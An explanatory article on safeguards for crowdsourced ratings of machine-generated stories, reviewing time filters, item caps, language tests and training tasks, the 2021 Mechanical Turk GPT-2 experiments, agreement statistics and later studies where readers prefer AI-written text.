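# Quality control in crowdsourced evaluation of generated text: time filters, item limits, proficiency tests and training tasks

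## Crowd ratings of generated text and how they go wrong

Crowdsourced evaluation measures how well a computer program writes by paying workers on an online marketplace small fees to read and score its texts, then averaging the scores. Researchers use it mainly on language models, which learn from large collections of text to produce new text. It matters most for open-ended writing such as stories, where automatic scores that count overlap with a human-written text carry little information. However, many of the workers' scores come from people who skimmed the text, misjudged it or read the scale in their own way. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) documented this problem and recommended four safeguards: filtering workers by the time they actually spend, limiting how many texts each may rate, testing their command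 of the language first, and giving them training tasks.

For years the usual marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). It opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to the former worker Kauffman (2026) in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026. The 2021 study ran there, and researchers still use the platform's vocabulary. A requester posts work, a crowd worker does it, and the unit of paid work is a HIT (human intelligence task), which in these studies usually means one text to rate. Newer studies recruit elsewhere. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), for instance, recruited its 131 lay judges on the platform Prolific.

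The set-up that Karpinska and colleagues adopted from common practice shows how the process works. The requester posts 200 stories as separate HITs and has three different workers complete each one. She may first set qualifications, which are entry conditions that the platform enforces, such as country of residence or approval history (the number and share of a worker's past HITs that requesters accepted). A worker who qualifies opens a HIT, reads a short prompt and a story of at most 150 words, and rates the story's grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. Each rating uses a Likert scale, which has a few ordered points, here from 1 ("lowest") to 5 ("highest"). The worker earns 20 cents if the requester approves the work, and can go on to rate other stories. The 600 judgments cost the researchers $144, including $120 in wages.

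The requester then averages the three ratings of each story, averages these story scores for each system, and compares the systems. If system A scores 3.9 for coherence and system B scores 3.6, and the difference is statistically significant, the paper reports that A writes more coherent stories. This procedure assumes that a rating depends mostly on the text and only a little on which worker accepted the HIT.

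Some studies replace rating scales with comparisons. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes evaluations in which readers choose the better of two stories or rank several, as well as rating studies as large as one in which crowd workers scored 1,056 stories on six criteria. Asking workers to choose between two texts avoids most disagreements about what a score of 3 means, but it doesn't stop them from choosing without reading either text.

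### Why stories are hard to rate

A requester who pays people to transcribe receipts can include one whose total she already knows and drop anyone who gets it wrong. She can't check likability ratings of stories this way, because they have no single correct answer. Two sensible readers can give the same story a 2 and a 4 without either being wrong, so one odd rating is poor evidence of carelessness.

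Quick readers also tend to miss the errors in machine-written text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* that once a model writes fluently, its errors are usually in content, such as a false fact or a contradiction of something earlier. Readers can spot a spelling mistake at a glance, but they notice a contradiction only if they still remember the earlier passage.

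"All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold" asked 780 MTurk workers to judge whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when they came from its more fluent successor, GPT-3, about what guessing would give. The paper also labelled 150 of the workers' explanations from the GPT-3 condition. Of those labels, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, style or tone, and 25% concerned what the text said. Guessing who wrote a text is a different task from rating its quality, so the chance-level score does not prove quality ratings worthless. The explanations are more worrying, because these workers looked more at form than at content, and GPT-3's text already had few flaws of form in 2021.

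Unclear questions on the rating form can also make the data unreliable, even when raters are careful. Reiter (2024), in the blog post *Human eval*, describes cases from a project in which several teams repeated earlier human evaluations. In one, a system had to define scientific terms, and for "etchplain" it produced "see etchplain". This is useless as a definition, but raters disagreed about whether it was fluent. In another, raters had to count redundancies and could not tell whether a repeated "low price range" counted as one, two or three.

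### Four faults and the safeguard for each

Some workers do not read the text they rate. Workers paid per HIT earn more per hour by clicking through, and a column of 4s looks the same whether or not they read the text. Ratings unrelated to the text pull every system's score towards the same average. If they make up 40% of the ratings, a true difference of 1.0 point between two systems shows up as 0.6. Researchers can guard against this by filtering on observed time, which they calculate from the intervals between a worker's successive HIT submissions. The duration MTurk reported was unreliable for this purpose because workers often accepted several HITs at once, and the clock ran on all of them while they worked on one.

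A few workers may also supply most of the ratings. MTurk set no maximum number of items per worker, so even in a study with dozens of workers, the results could mostly reflect the taste of two or three. Suppose 60 workers share 600 ratings and one of them scores everything a full point too low. If everyone rates ten items, that worker lowers the overall average by less than 0.02. If the same worker rates 300, the average falls by half a point. If most of those 300 ratings are for one system, that system could lose the comparison because of one strict worker. An item cap, which limits how many items each worker may rate in a study, reduces this effect without anyone having to decide whether the strict worker was wrong.

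Weak language skills do the most harm to ratings that require close reading. A worker can follow the gist of an English story and still miss that "she" in the fourth sentence now refers to the wrong sister. Requesters usually use country of residence as a proxy for language ability, but this excludes fluent speakers who live elsewhere and admits people who disguise their location. A proficiency test before the rating task measures language ability directly.

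Careful readers with perfect English can still use the scale differently. One might reserve a 5 for writing as good as a published author's, while another gives it to any text without typing errors. Rating forms do little to prevent this, since 19 of 24 papers with five-point scales that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed labelled only the two ends. Workers may also adjust to what they have just read, so someone who has seen only weak stories may rate a mediocre one generously. Training tasks, which are practice items with feedback, are meant to improve calibration, or how closely a worker's use of the scale matches that of other workers and the range of quality in the material. Unlike the other safeguards, they exclude nobody and are meant to change how workers rate.

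In the 2021 experiments, the workers who worked on many HITs at once often also rated the most items. A time filter and an item cap may therefore remove many of the same ratings.

All four safeguards act on workers, but requesters cause some of the problems. For *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) spent a week in August 2021 recording the language and speech tasks on MTurk through a new worker's account. Of the 56 different HITs they could open or preview, 14 had technical problems and 12 had incomplete instructions, which typically listed categories but explained only some of them. Time limits and language tests cannot make up for missing definitions. Of the 54 HITs for which workers had recorded pay, 24 paid less than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage, and low pay gives workers a reason to hurry. Requesters who reject whole batches because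 of bad data also damage the approval history of people who did the work properly, which makes that history a worse filter for the next requester.

### Three yardsticks for better data

When researchers report that a safeguard improved the ratings, they could mean that workers agree with each other more, that workers more reliably distinguish texts already known to be good from those known to be bad, or that the ratings are closer to those of experts. Researchers easily shift between these meanings, and a safeguard can improve ratings in one sense without changing the others.

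Agreement is the cheapest to compute, since it needs nothing beyond the ratings. A simple count of matching answers misleads, because if nearly everybody answers 4, two workers who never read a word will match most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For a rating scale with evenly spaced points, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the study, which is roughly what randomly shuffling the ratings among the items would produce. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly on each item, about 0 when ratings of the same item are no more alike than ratings across items, and negative when they are less alike. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits crowd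 work, where different people rate different items.

A hypothetical example shows how little alpha can reveal about whether ratings are correct. Four workers rate four stories for coherence. People wrote stories A and B, which are coherent but contain typing errors. A model wrote C and D, which have no typing errors but contradict themselves. In C, for example, the narrator's brother dies in the second sentence and drives the narrator home in the last. Workers 1, 2 and 3 only glance at the spelling, while worker 4 reads the stories.

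| Story | Writer | Expert | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| B | person | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | model | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| D | model | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Observed disagreement among the first three workers is zero, so alpha is exactly 1. Their ratings separate the two kinds of story by two points, 4.5 against 2.5, but in the wrong direction. The rank correlation between their ratings and the expert's is −0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With worker 4 included, observed disagreement is 3.25, expected disagreement is 3.43, and alpha falls to 0.05. A researcher who judged the data by agreement would therefore remove worker 4, the only one who had read the stories, and report an alpha of 1.

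Removing the raters who differ most from the rest raises alpha because the formula subtracts a fraction with disagreement in the numerator. This happens whether those raters were guessing or were the only ones paying attention, so the higher agreement is not evidence that removing them was justified.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened MTurk workers to rate summaries. Dropping one worker who agreed poorly with the others raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. That worker had also mostly submitted answers before a person reading at 130 words a minute could have finished the article. The timing is the evidence against the worker, since alpha would have risen even if the worker had been right. They later applied MACE, a statistical filter that estimates each worker's competence from the ratings alone, to 276 workers who had not gone through their screening. At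 the strictest setting, alpha reached 0.754, but the filter kept only 7.6% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 HITs with no ratings.

Their results also show that high agreement among workers is not evidence that their ratings are correct. When judging how much of one summary's content appeared in another, screened workers reached an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for unscreened workers. On a random sample of 50 of those questions, the correlation between the screened workers and experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to establish that the workers were wrong, but it also provides no evidence that they were right. Experts do not reliably agree more than crowd workers either. On an earlier task, three researchers reached at most 0.268 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters, while the best pair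 of screened workers reached 0.55. Split-half reliability, which correlates the system scores from two halves of a study that share no workers and no documents, also cannot detect a mistake that both halves repeat.

To test whether workers can tell good text from bad, a researcher needs texts whose order of quality is known in advance, and one way to get them is to insert errors. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging whether long summaries are faithful to their sources, describes a trial in which researchers inserted mistakes into summaries. MTurk workers with approval ratings above 90% and Amazon's "Master's qualification" gave the right yes-or-no answer 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience hired through Upwork. The freelancers also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.15 for the MTurk workers. Accuracy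 and agreement probably rise together in most cases, since careful readers tend to notice the same things. This is why researchers often use agreement as a substitute for accuracy, although workers who all skim can also agree with each other.

The other common test of this kind is whether raters prefer a reference text, written by a human for the same prompt, to the generated text. In 2021, Karpinska and colleagues could reasonably expect human stories to beat GPT-2's. That expectation is now less reliable. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers preferred AI-generated excerpts to those of expert human writers. Raters who don't rate the human text higher may now be right, so planted errors are the safer test.

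Agreement with experts is a strict test of crowd ratings when the question has a right answer, such as whether a plot contradicts itself. If trained readers see a contradiction and the crowd does not, the crowd is wrong. The test is less suitable for ratings of enjoyment. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews studies in which lay readers often preferred AI-written texts while expert judges consistently favoured human ones. The lay readers may have been careless, or they may have read carefully and liked different things, and the correlation with experts would look the same either way. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* kept its two panels, 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges, because experts do not represent ordinary readers. A safeguard that made the lay judges agree with the writers would have improved the data only if the study aimed to measure writers' opinions.

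### How often papers report safeguards

The best count of what papers reported in the years just before the four recommendations comes from Karpinska and colleagues themselves. They reviewed 45 papers that used MTurk to evaluate open-ended English text, published between 2018 and 2020 at three leading conferences on language processing. Worker qualifications were missing from 32 papers, pay from 35, and the number of people who rated the texts from 14. Only 11 mentioned a restriction to English-speaking countries or a language test. The appendix shows that these checks were weaker than that description suggests, since six papers required residence in an English-speaking country, four asked for native speakers and one relied on what workers reported about themselves. Only one paper gave the time that workers had actually spent.

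Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made a broader count in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They used language models to search 9,172 papers from the field's main conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 1,891 that seemed to have people evaluate long-form generated text. They then coded a sample from 2024 and 2025 by hand, which came to 284 papers after they excluded those that did not fit. Of these, 22% reported any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings, and only 6% reported any data filtering, which covers attention checks and the removal of outliers. About 14% stated who could or could not take part, and 46% reported agreement between raters. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details they looked for.

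The 22% includes papers that used training periods, trial runs or preliminary tests of the raters, which resemble some of the four safeguards. It also includes papers that kept only the samples on which every rater agreed, which guarantees perfect agreement in what remains and may discard the texts that were hard to judge.

These figures count what papers report, and practice may differ. A team can run an attention check and leave it out of an eight-page paper, so the true share that used one is probably higher than 6%. On the other hand, the coding was lenient, because a paper was credited for any information on a point, however thin. The coders also looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper. Many of the raters were not crowd workers. Among the papers that gave some background on their raters, 31% had recruited students, 50% people they called domain experts and 13% the papers'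 own authors. An English test or a check for random clicking would make little sense for a panel of three colleagues. Because 65% of the papers do not report where they found their raters, the review cannot give a rate for crowd studies alone. Comparing it with the 2021 survey would not show a trend, because that survey covered only MTurk studies of open-ended writing, and only 13 of the 284 papers in the later review were about generating stories.

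## The 2021 story-rating experiments behind the four recommendations

Papers leave out who rated the texts, which matters mainly if the choice of raters affects the scores. To check whether it does, Karpinska and colleagues bought ratings of the same stories several times, varying the entry conditions for raters, the day and the presentation of the text.

The stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of 303,358 stories that Reddit users wrote in reply to short prompts. The researchers drew 200 prompts at random, took a human story for each, and cut it at the end of a sentence to at most 150 words. For the machine-written stories, they used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained it further on other stories from the collection, gave it the same 200 prompts, and cut its output in the same way. The two sets had almost the same average length, so raters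 could not use length to tell them apart.

Following the usual set-up, three workers scored each story for grammar, coherence (how well its sentences fitted together), likability and relevance. All the runs started on weekdays between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, and together they cost about $1,500.

Each worker could take part in only one run. This stopped workers from judging a story they had already seen, but it also means that any two runs had different workers, in addition to whatever the researchers changed on purpose.

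### Approval and location filters

The early runs used only human stories. The researchers expected these to score high on everything except perhaps likability, which is a matter of taste, so they treated higher averages as a sign of better raters. The first run had no entry conditions. They then required an approval rate above 90%, added a minimum of 1,000 approved HITs, and finally admitted only workers in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. They repeated the run with all three filters on two more days. The table gives the average score for each run, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

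| Workers admitted | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 4.05 (0.08) | 3.92 (0.02) | 3.66 (0.13) | 3.64 (0.02) |
| Approval above 90% | 4.16 (0.07) | 4.07 (0.06) | 3.67 (0.07) | 3.68 (0.08) |
| Also 1,000 approved HITs | 3.91 (0.05) | 3.85 (0.08) | 3.60 (0.18) | 3.63 (0.07) |
| Also English-speaking country, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
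| Same filters, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Same filters, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |

The approval filters made no clear difference. Requiring 1,000 approved HITs lowered all four averages, but this is more likely due to chance than to experienced workers being worse raters, as the researchers' own standard would imply. Filtering by approval rate was unlikely to help much because requesters rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more, so a 90% threshold lets nearly everyone in.

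The location filter may improve agreement, but it clearly doesn't guarantee usable data. When the researchers added it, alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.21 for grammar and from 0.18 to 0.27 for relevance. From that run alone, they could have reported that restricting the task to English-speaking countries improves agreement. On day 2, with the same filters and the same stories, alpha for grammar was −0.03, which is no better than chance. It returned to 0.18 on day 3. Two of the three runs with the location filter had higher agreement on grammar and relevance than any run without it, but one run per setting is too few to measure the filter's effect.

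The averages also changed. Likability rose from 3.37 on day 1 to 3.73 on day 2, even though the texts were identical, and the researchers found the difference significant (p < 0.001). If the day 1 stories had come from one system and the day 2 stories from another, a paper could have reported that readers enjoyed the second system's stories more.

Each run drew new workers, and a few of them rated a large share of the stories, so a handful of people could shift the result. This is a more likely explanation than the day of the week. The significance tests make the problem worse because they treat the 600 ratings in a run as independent. Thirty ratings from one strict worker give much less information than thirty ratings from thirty workers, and a test that ignores this will too often show a significant difference between texts when only the workers differ.

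### GPT-2 stories rated alone

In the next run, workers who met all three filters rated GPT-2's stories and saw no human ones. Most of the papers in the 2021 survey had collected their ratings this way. The workers rated the stories 3.94 for grammar, 3.82 for coherence, 3.44 for relevance and 3.42 for likability, close to the scores other workers had given the human stories.

The next table shows how much higher the human stories scored than GPT-2's in each comparison. An asterisk marks a difference that was significant at the 5% level in the researchers' tests.

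| Raters and presentation | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, separate runs, human scores from day 1 | 0.06 | 0.29* | 0.27* | −0.05 |
| Workers, separate runs, human scores from day 2 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.27* | 0.31* |
| Workers, separate runs, human scores from day 3 | 0.04 | 0.23* | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | 0.01 | 0.44* | 0.79* | 0.49* |
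| Three English teachers | −0.06 | 0.65* | 1.28* | 0.73* |
| Three teachers hired on Upwork | 0.03 | 0.56* | 1.00* | 0.40* |

The paper's summary is that workers fail to distinguish the two kinds of story when they rate them separately, but the first three rows show something slightly different. Human stories scored significantly higher on at least one attribute every day, though the attributes varied, and with these filters GPT-2 never scored significantly higher on any. A team that collected its human ratings on day 1 would have concluded that GPT-2 was less coherent and less relevant but just as enjoyable. On day 2, it would have found GPT-2 less relevant and less enjoyable, with no significant difference in coherence. The ratings contained some information about quality, but too little to make the result for any particular attribute reliable.

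### Both stories side by side

The researchers suspected that workers who saw only GPT-2's stories had started scoring more generously. To test this, they put the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt into one HIT and asked new workers, chosen with the same filters, to rate both on all four attributes.

GPT-2 now scored 3.39 for coherence against 3.83 for the human stories, 2.70 against 3.49 for relevance, and 2.99 against 3.48 for likability. Grammar scores stayed level at 3.82 and 3.83, which is plausible because GPT-2's sentences were mostly grammatical.

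Most of the change came from lower scores for GPT-2. Its relevance score was 0.74 lower than when workers saw its stories alone, and its coherence and likability scores were each 0.43 lower. This fits the researchers' explanation. A story that mentions a dragon may seem relevant enough to a prompt about a dragon until the worker reads another story that answers the prompt.

Pairing also makes the comparison less noisy, because when the same worker rates both stories, that worker's strictness lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. Lower noise can't explain the larger average gap, since strict and lenient workers should balance out over many separate runs. Workers must have rated differently when they saw the two stories together. Some may have done so because two stories on one page suggest that the requester expects one to be better. The experiment cannot separate that effect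 from better calibration.

The researchers ran the side-by-side task only once, so its exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, its relevance gap of 0.79 is about three times the largest in the separate runs, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Agreement hardly changed. In the side-by-side run, alpha for coherence was 0.07 for the human stories and 0.04 for GPT-2's, and alpha for likability was −0.04 for GPT-2's stories. A researcher who judged the new design by agreement would have seen no benefit, although on average the workers had become much better at telling the two sets of stories apart.

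Putting two stories in one HIT was also slightly cheaper. Each HIT paid 35 cents, so wages for all 400 stories came to $210, compared with $240 for two separate runs at 20 cents a story.

### The English teachers

For comparison, the researchers recruited three English teachers from their own networks. Each had a degree in teaching English as a second language or a certificate in teaching English to speakers of other languages. They rated the 200 human stories, then the 200 GPT-2 stories a week later, using the same interface as the workers. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set.

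Despite the week between the two sets, the teachers rated the human stories clearly higher than GPT-2's for coherence (4.38 and 3.73), relevance (3.82 and 2.54) and likability (3.69 and 2.96). Like the workers, they found no real difference in grammar (4.50 and 4.56).

The paper's text exaggerates how differently teachers and workers rated GPT-2, because it compares the teachers' scores for GPT-2 with the workers' day 1 scores for human stories. The paper's own results table allows the proper comparison:

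| GPT-2 stories, rated alone | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Teachers | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The teachers' and workers' coherence scores for the GPT-2 stories differed by only 0.09. The teachers found a larger coherence gap between the human and GPT-2 stories mainly because they scored the human stories higher than the workers, who had rated them between 3.92 and 4.11. The workers rated GPT-2's relevance 0.90 points higher than the teachers did, which was too generous if the teachers were right. The teachers said relevance was the easiest thing to judge in these stories, since many soon wandered from the prompt. They found coherence the hardest because they assumed a human author and spent time trying to work out what that author meant.

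Even the teachers often disagreed about individual stories. Their alpha for the coherence of human stories was 0.14, the same as the workers' on day 1. For the grammar of GPT-2's stories it was 0.00, although all three teachers gave the same score to 49 of the 200. Alpha can be low despite such matches when scores vary little, and the teachers gave nearly all of these stories high marks for grammar. The relevance of GPT-2's stories did vary, and the teachers' alpha for it was 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the workers.

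Some of the disagreement was easy to resolve. Two of the teachers met to review 60 of the stories on which they had differed most, leaving out likability. They first rated each story again without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them no longer agreed with her own earlier rating. In other cases, one teacher lacked background knowledge that the story relied on, or one marked slang as bad grammar while the other accepted it because it suited the prompt. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. Workers who never meet can't correct mistakes or agree on what a question means in this way.

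The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, so differences in how strictly individuals rate did not affect the comparison between the sets. They had also rated 200 stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, while most crowd workers rated one or two in total. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the teachers' advantage came from their profession and how much from practice and from having the same people rate every story.

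All three teachers had also rated the human stories first, and they might have become stricter or more tired by the second week. Later work makes this explanation unlikely. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired other certified teachers to rate 200 human and 200 GPT-2 stories from the same collection. Their first panel rated the GPT-2 stories before the human ones and still preferred the human stories on all four attributes, with 4.29 against 3.19 for coherence. A second panel rated all 400 in random order. It gave the human stories 4.35 for coherence and 3.71 for relevance, and the GPT-2 stories 3.49 and 2.37.

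Karpinska and colleagues had also repeated their own teacher experiment with three certified teachers from Upwork, who again preferred the human stories for coherence, relevance and likability. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because two tables in the paper's appendix give different relevance gaps, 1.00 and 1.23, though both tables favor the human stories. Altogether, four panels of three teachers rated human stories above GPT-2's on these three attributes.

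### What the ratings cost

Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on MTurk, $187.50 from the teachers in the researchers' networks (30% more than MTurk), and $262.50 from the teachers on Upwork (82% more than MTurk).

These prices assume that every rating is usable. A time filter removed about 42% of the workers' ratings on average, leaving roughly 348 of 600 at 41 cents each. Ratings from the first group of teachers cost 31 cents each and those from Upwork cost 44 cents, so the crowd saved little or no money. Its remaining advantage is that a requester can get dozens of different readers. Three teachers are a very small sample if the aim is to find out what the public enjoys.

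### Four recommendations, one of them tried

Karpinska and colleagues tried only one of the four safeguards they recommended, the time filter, and they applied it after collecting the ratings. They removed workers whose median time was under 40 seconds and reported new averages for the human stories from day 2. They did not report whether the remaining workers were better at distinguishing human stories from GPT-2's, which would have been a more useful test.

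The other three recommendations came from the researchers' observations. They proposed limiting how many stories each worker could rate because a few workers had rated a large share of them. They proposed a language test after workers outside English-speaking countries gave the human stories lower scores, but they had compared only locations and had not measured anyone's English. They proposed training because the teachers said they had needed practice before their ratings settled. All three proposals are reasonable, but the 2021 experiments provide no direct evidence of how well they work.

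The clearest improvement came from showing workers both stories together instead of the model's text alone. This is not one of the four recommendations, but the paper recommends it separately, along with using expert raters whenever possible. These two pieces of advice have the best experimental support in the study.

### When the model may write better than the reference

The side-by-side ratings count as an improvement only because GPT-2's stories were worse than the human-written ones, as the teachers confirmed. Recent studies show why a requester usually can't assume that current models write worse than people.

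*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from the same WritingPrompts collection with 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A group of 115 volunteers rated them from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, one story at a time and without knowing who had written it. The models' stories scored higher for authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration (3.54 against 3.17). The other nine differences were not significant. The models averaged 3.27 for overall creativity and the human writers 3.16.

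These results don't prove that the stories were equally good. The volunteers rated each story separately, much as the workers did in 2021 when they gave GPT-2 nearly the same scores as human writers. Each text received only about 2.2 ratings. About 91% of the volunteers were native speakers of Italian, and the human stories in the Italian version were machine translations. The models' two advantages are also uncertain, because a standard correction for eleven tests would require a p-value below about 0.0045, and theirs were 0.025 and 0.005. Still, a researcher could no longer conclude from these scores, as in 2021, that something must be wrong with the raters.

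Side-by-side comparisons give stronger evidence because each reader sees both texts, so poor calibration between separate runs cannot explain the preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers chose between two excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by a model, without knowing which was which. When the models worked from instructions and examples, 516 general readers recruited on Prolific tended to choose the AI text for its writing quality, while 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human text. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of the author it was imitating, both groups favoured the AI, with an estimated chance of winning on quality of 58% among the trained readers and 70% among the general ones.

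A larger study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg supports the same conclusion. Its 1,682 participants rated AI-generated stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The ratings were not blind, because the researchers told participants, sometimes falsely, whether a person or an AI had written the text.

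Readers still rate human text higher in some settings. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), which trains models to retell stories, three annotators who did not know the source consistently rated the human originals above the models' versions. The result depends on the model, the task and the readers, so a requester can't know it before collecting the ratings.

This changes what the 2021 methods can show. The comparison across three days is still valid because it used the same texts each time and required no assumption about who writes better. Putting two stories side by side should still cancel out differences in strictness, but a wider gap in favour of the human story no longer proves that a safeguard worked.

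Planted errors avoid this problem, and a similar test works for relevance. The requester can show some workers a story with its own prompt and others the same story with an unrelated story's prompt. Careful readers should give the mismatched version a much lower relevance score, whoever wrote the story. The requester can then see whether workers with a safeguard or workers without one lower their scores more for the mismatched versions.

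## Filtering workers by observed time on task

Nobody can read and rate a 150-word story in five seconds, so a very short time is good evidence that a worker skipped the text. A time filter doesn't depend on the worker's scores, so it will keep someone who dislikes every story but spends a minute on each, whereas a filter based on agreement might remove that person for having unusual opinions. However, it is hard to find out how long a worker spent, because the figure MTurk supplied was often far too high.

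### Why the reported duration misleads

MTurk's WorkTimeInSeconds field recorded the time from when a worker accepted a HIT to when they submitted it, including any time the HIT sat waiting in another browser tab.

The error grows with the number of open HITs. Suppose a worker accepts n HITs together and spends t seconds on each without a break. The first has a reported duration of t, the second 2t, the third 3t, and so on, which gives:

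average reported duration = t × (n + 1) ÷ 2

A worker who accepts 20 HITs at once and spends 13 seconds on each has an average reported duration of 137 seconds, more than ten times the actual time.

Breaks further inflate the recorded working time. *STORIUM* (2020), which introduced a collection of stories and a platform for evaluating story-writing models, also had MTurk workers rate some of the generated text. Workers accepted several tasks, waited a few minutes, and then submitted them in quick succession, so the reported duration averaged ten minutes, more than enough to read everything on the page. The researchers concluded from the median time between submissions that most workers had not read the story context. *STORIUM* was the only one of the 45 papers in the 2021 survey to give actual working times.

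### Calculating observed time

Observed time corrects for overlapping HITs by starting the clock only when the worker could have turned to the HIT in question:

observed time = submission time − the later of (acceptance time, the same worker's previous submission)

A worker's first HIT has no previous submission, so its observed time starts when the worker accepts it. Karpinska and colleagues calculated their intervals between submissions from the start and end times of each HIT.

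The acceptance time matters when workers take HITs one by one. If a worker submits a HIT at noon, has lunch, accepts another at 1:00 and submits it at 1:01, the gap between submissions is 61 minutes but the observed time is one minute. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) found that workers spent a total of 103.6 minutes between HITs on average, probably in part searching for new ones or waiting for pages to load.

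In the following example, a worker accepts three HITs at 10:00:00, does something else for almost six minutes, and then spends 13 seconds on each.

| HIT | Accepted | Submitted | Reported duration | Observed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | 10:06:00 | 360 s | 360 s |
| 2 | 10:00:00 | 10:06:13 | 373 s | 13 s |
| 3 | 10:00:00 | 10:06:26 | 386 s | 13 s |

The formula corrects the times for the second and third HITs, but the first still includes the wait. The worker's mean observed time is therefore 129 seconds, which would make the worker look careful. The median is 13 seconds, the time the worker actually spent on each story. The 2021 study judged workers by their medians for this reason.

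One worker in that study had a mean reported duration of 360 seconds, but a mean observed time of 22 seconds and a median of 13. That median was about a quarter of the fastest English teacher's time, so the teacher took roughly 50 seconds per story.

### Workers who submit in bursts

The median fails if a worker reads first and submits later. For example, a worker might open ten stories in ten tabs, spend a minute reading and rating each, and then submit all ten, two seconds apart. The first HIT would have an observed time of ten minutes and the other nine would have two seconds each. The median would be two seconds, so a time filter would remove a careful worker.

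From the acceptance and submission times alone, this worker looks much like one who waited ten minutes and then rushed through ten stories. The requester may be able to tell them apart by the length of the short gaps. Two seconds is too short even to choose four ratings, so the worker must have filled in the forms earlier. A 13-second gap is more suspicious because it is long enough to click through a form without reading.

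The mean is useful because bursts only move time from one HIT to another. If workers submit HITs in roughly the order they accepted them, their observed times add up to the whole period in which they had work open. Their mean observed time is then an upper limit on the average time they spent per story, apart from any reading they did in a preview before accepting. The worker with the 13-second median had a mean of only 22 seconds, so careful reading before a burst of submissions can't explain the short times. Reading 150 words in 22 seconds would require more than 400 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings.

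The median also does little to correct for interruptions when a worker rates only one or two stories, as most did in 2021. For someone with a single HIT, the median is that HIT's full time, including any interruption. The filter is more reliable for workers who rate dozens of stories, and their ratings matter more because a few of them rated over half the stories.

Timing inside the page avoids many of these problems. *Autocompletion interfaces make crowd workers slower, but their use promotes response diversity* (2017) ignored the acceptance time because workers sometimes open a series of HITs and process them later. Instead, a script on the page recorded when workers first typed, last typed and submitted. For a rating task, the equivalent would be the time of each click on the scale. For later experiments, the researchers also planned to record when the browser window was active.

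Even with detailed records, researchers must decide what counts as work. *TurkScanner* (2019), a project to predict the hourly pay of small tasks, timed each HIT in several ways: its total duration, the time its window was in focus, and the time a worker recorded with a start button. After each HIT, workers chose the most accurate measure or entered their own estimate. The button's timer ran on only one HIT at a time, even when workers switched between tabs.

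### Setting a minimum time

A requester can estimate the shortest plausible time from the length of the text and a fast but realistic reading speed:

minimum time = words ÷ words read per minute × 60 + seconds needed to answer

The time filter depends heavily on the assumed reading speed. Zhang and colleagues used 130 words a minute. *Menselijke evaluatie van geautomatiseerde tekstvereenvoudiging door middel van crowdsourcing* (Vandeghinste, van Doeslaar and Vanroy) used a normal range of 220 to 350 words a minute for a Dutch web app in which volunteers rate simplified sentences. The table applies these speeds to a 150-word story, with an assumed ten seconds for the four ratings.

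| Reading speed | Reading only | Reading and rating |
|---|---|---|
| 130 words a minute | 69 s | 79 s |
| 220 words a minute | 41 s | 51 s |
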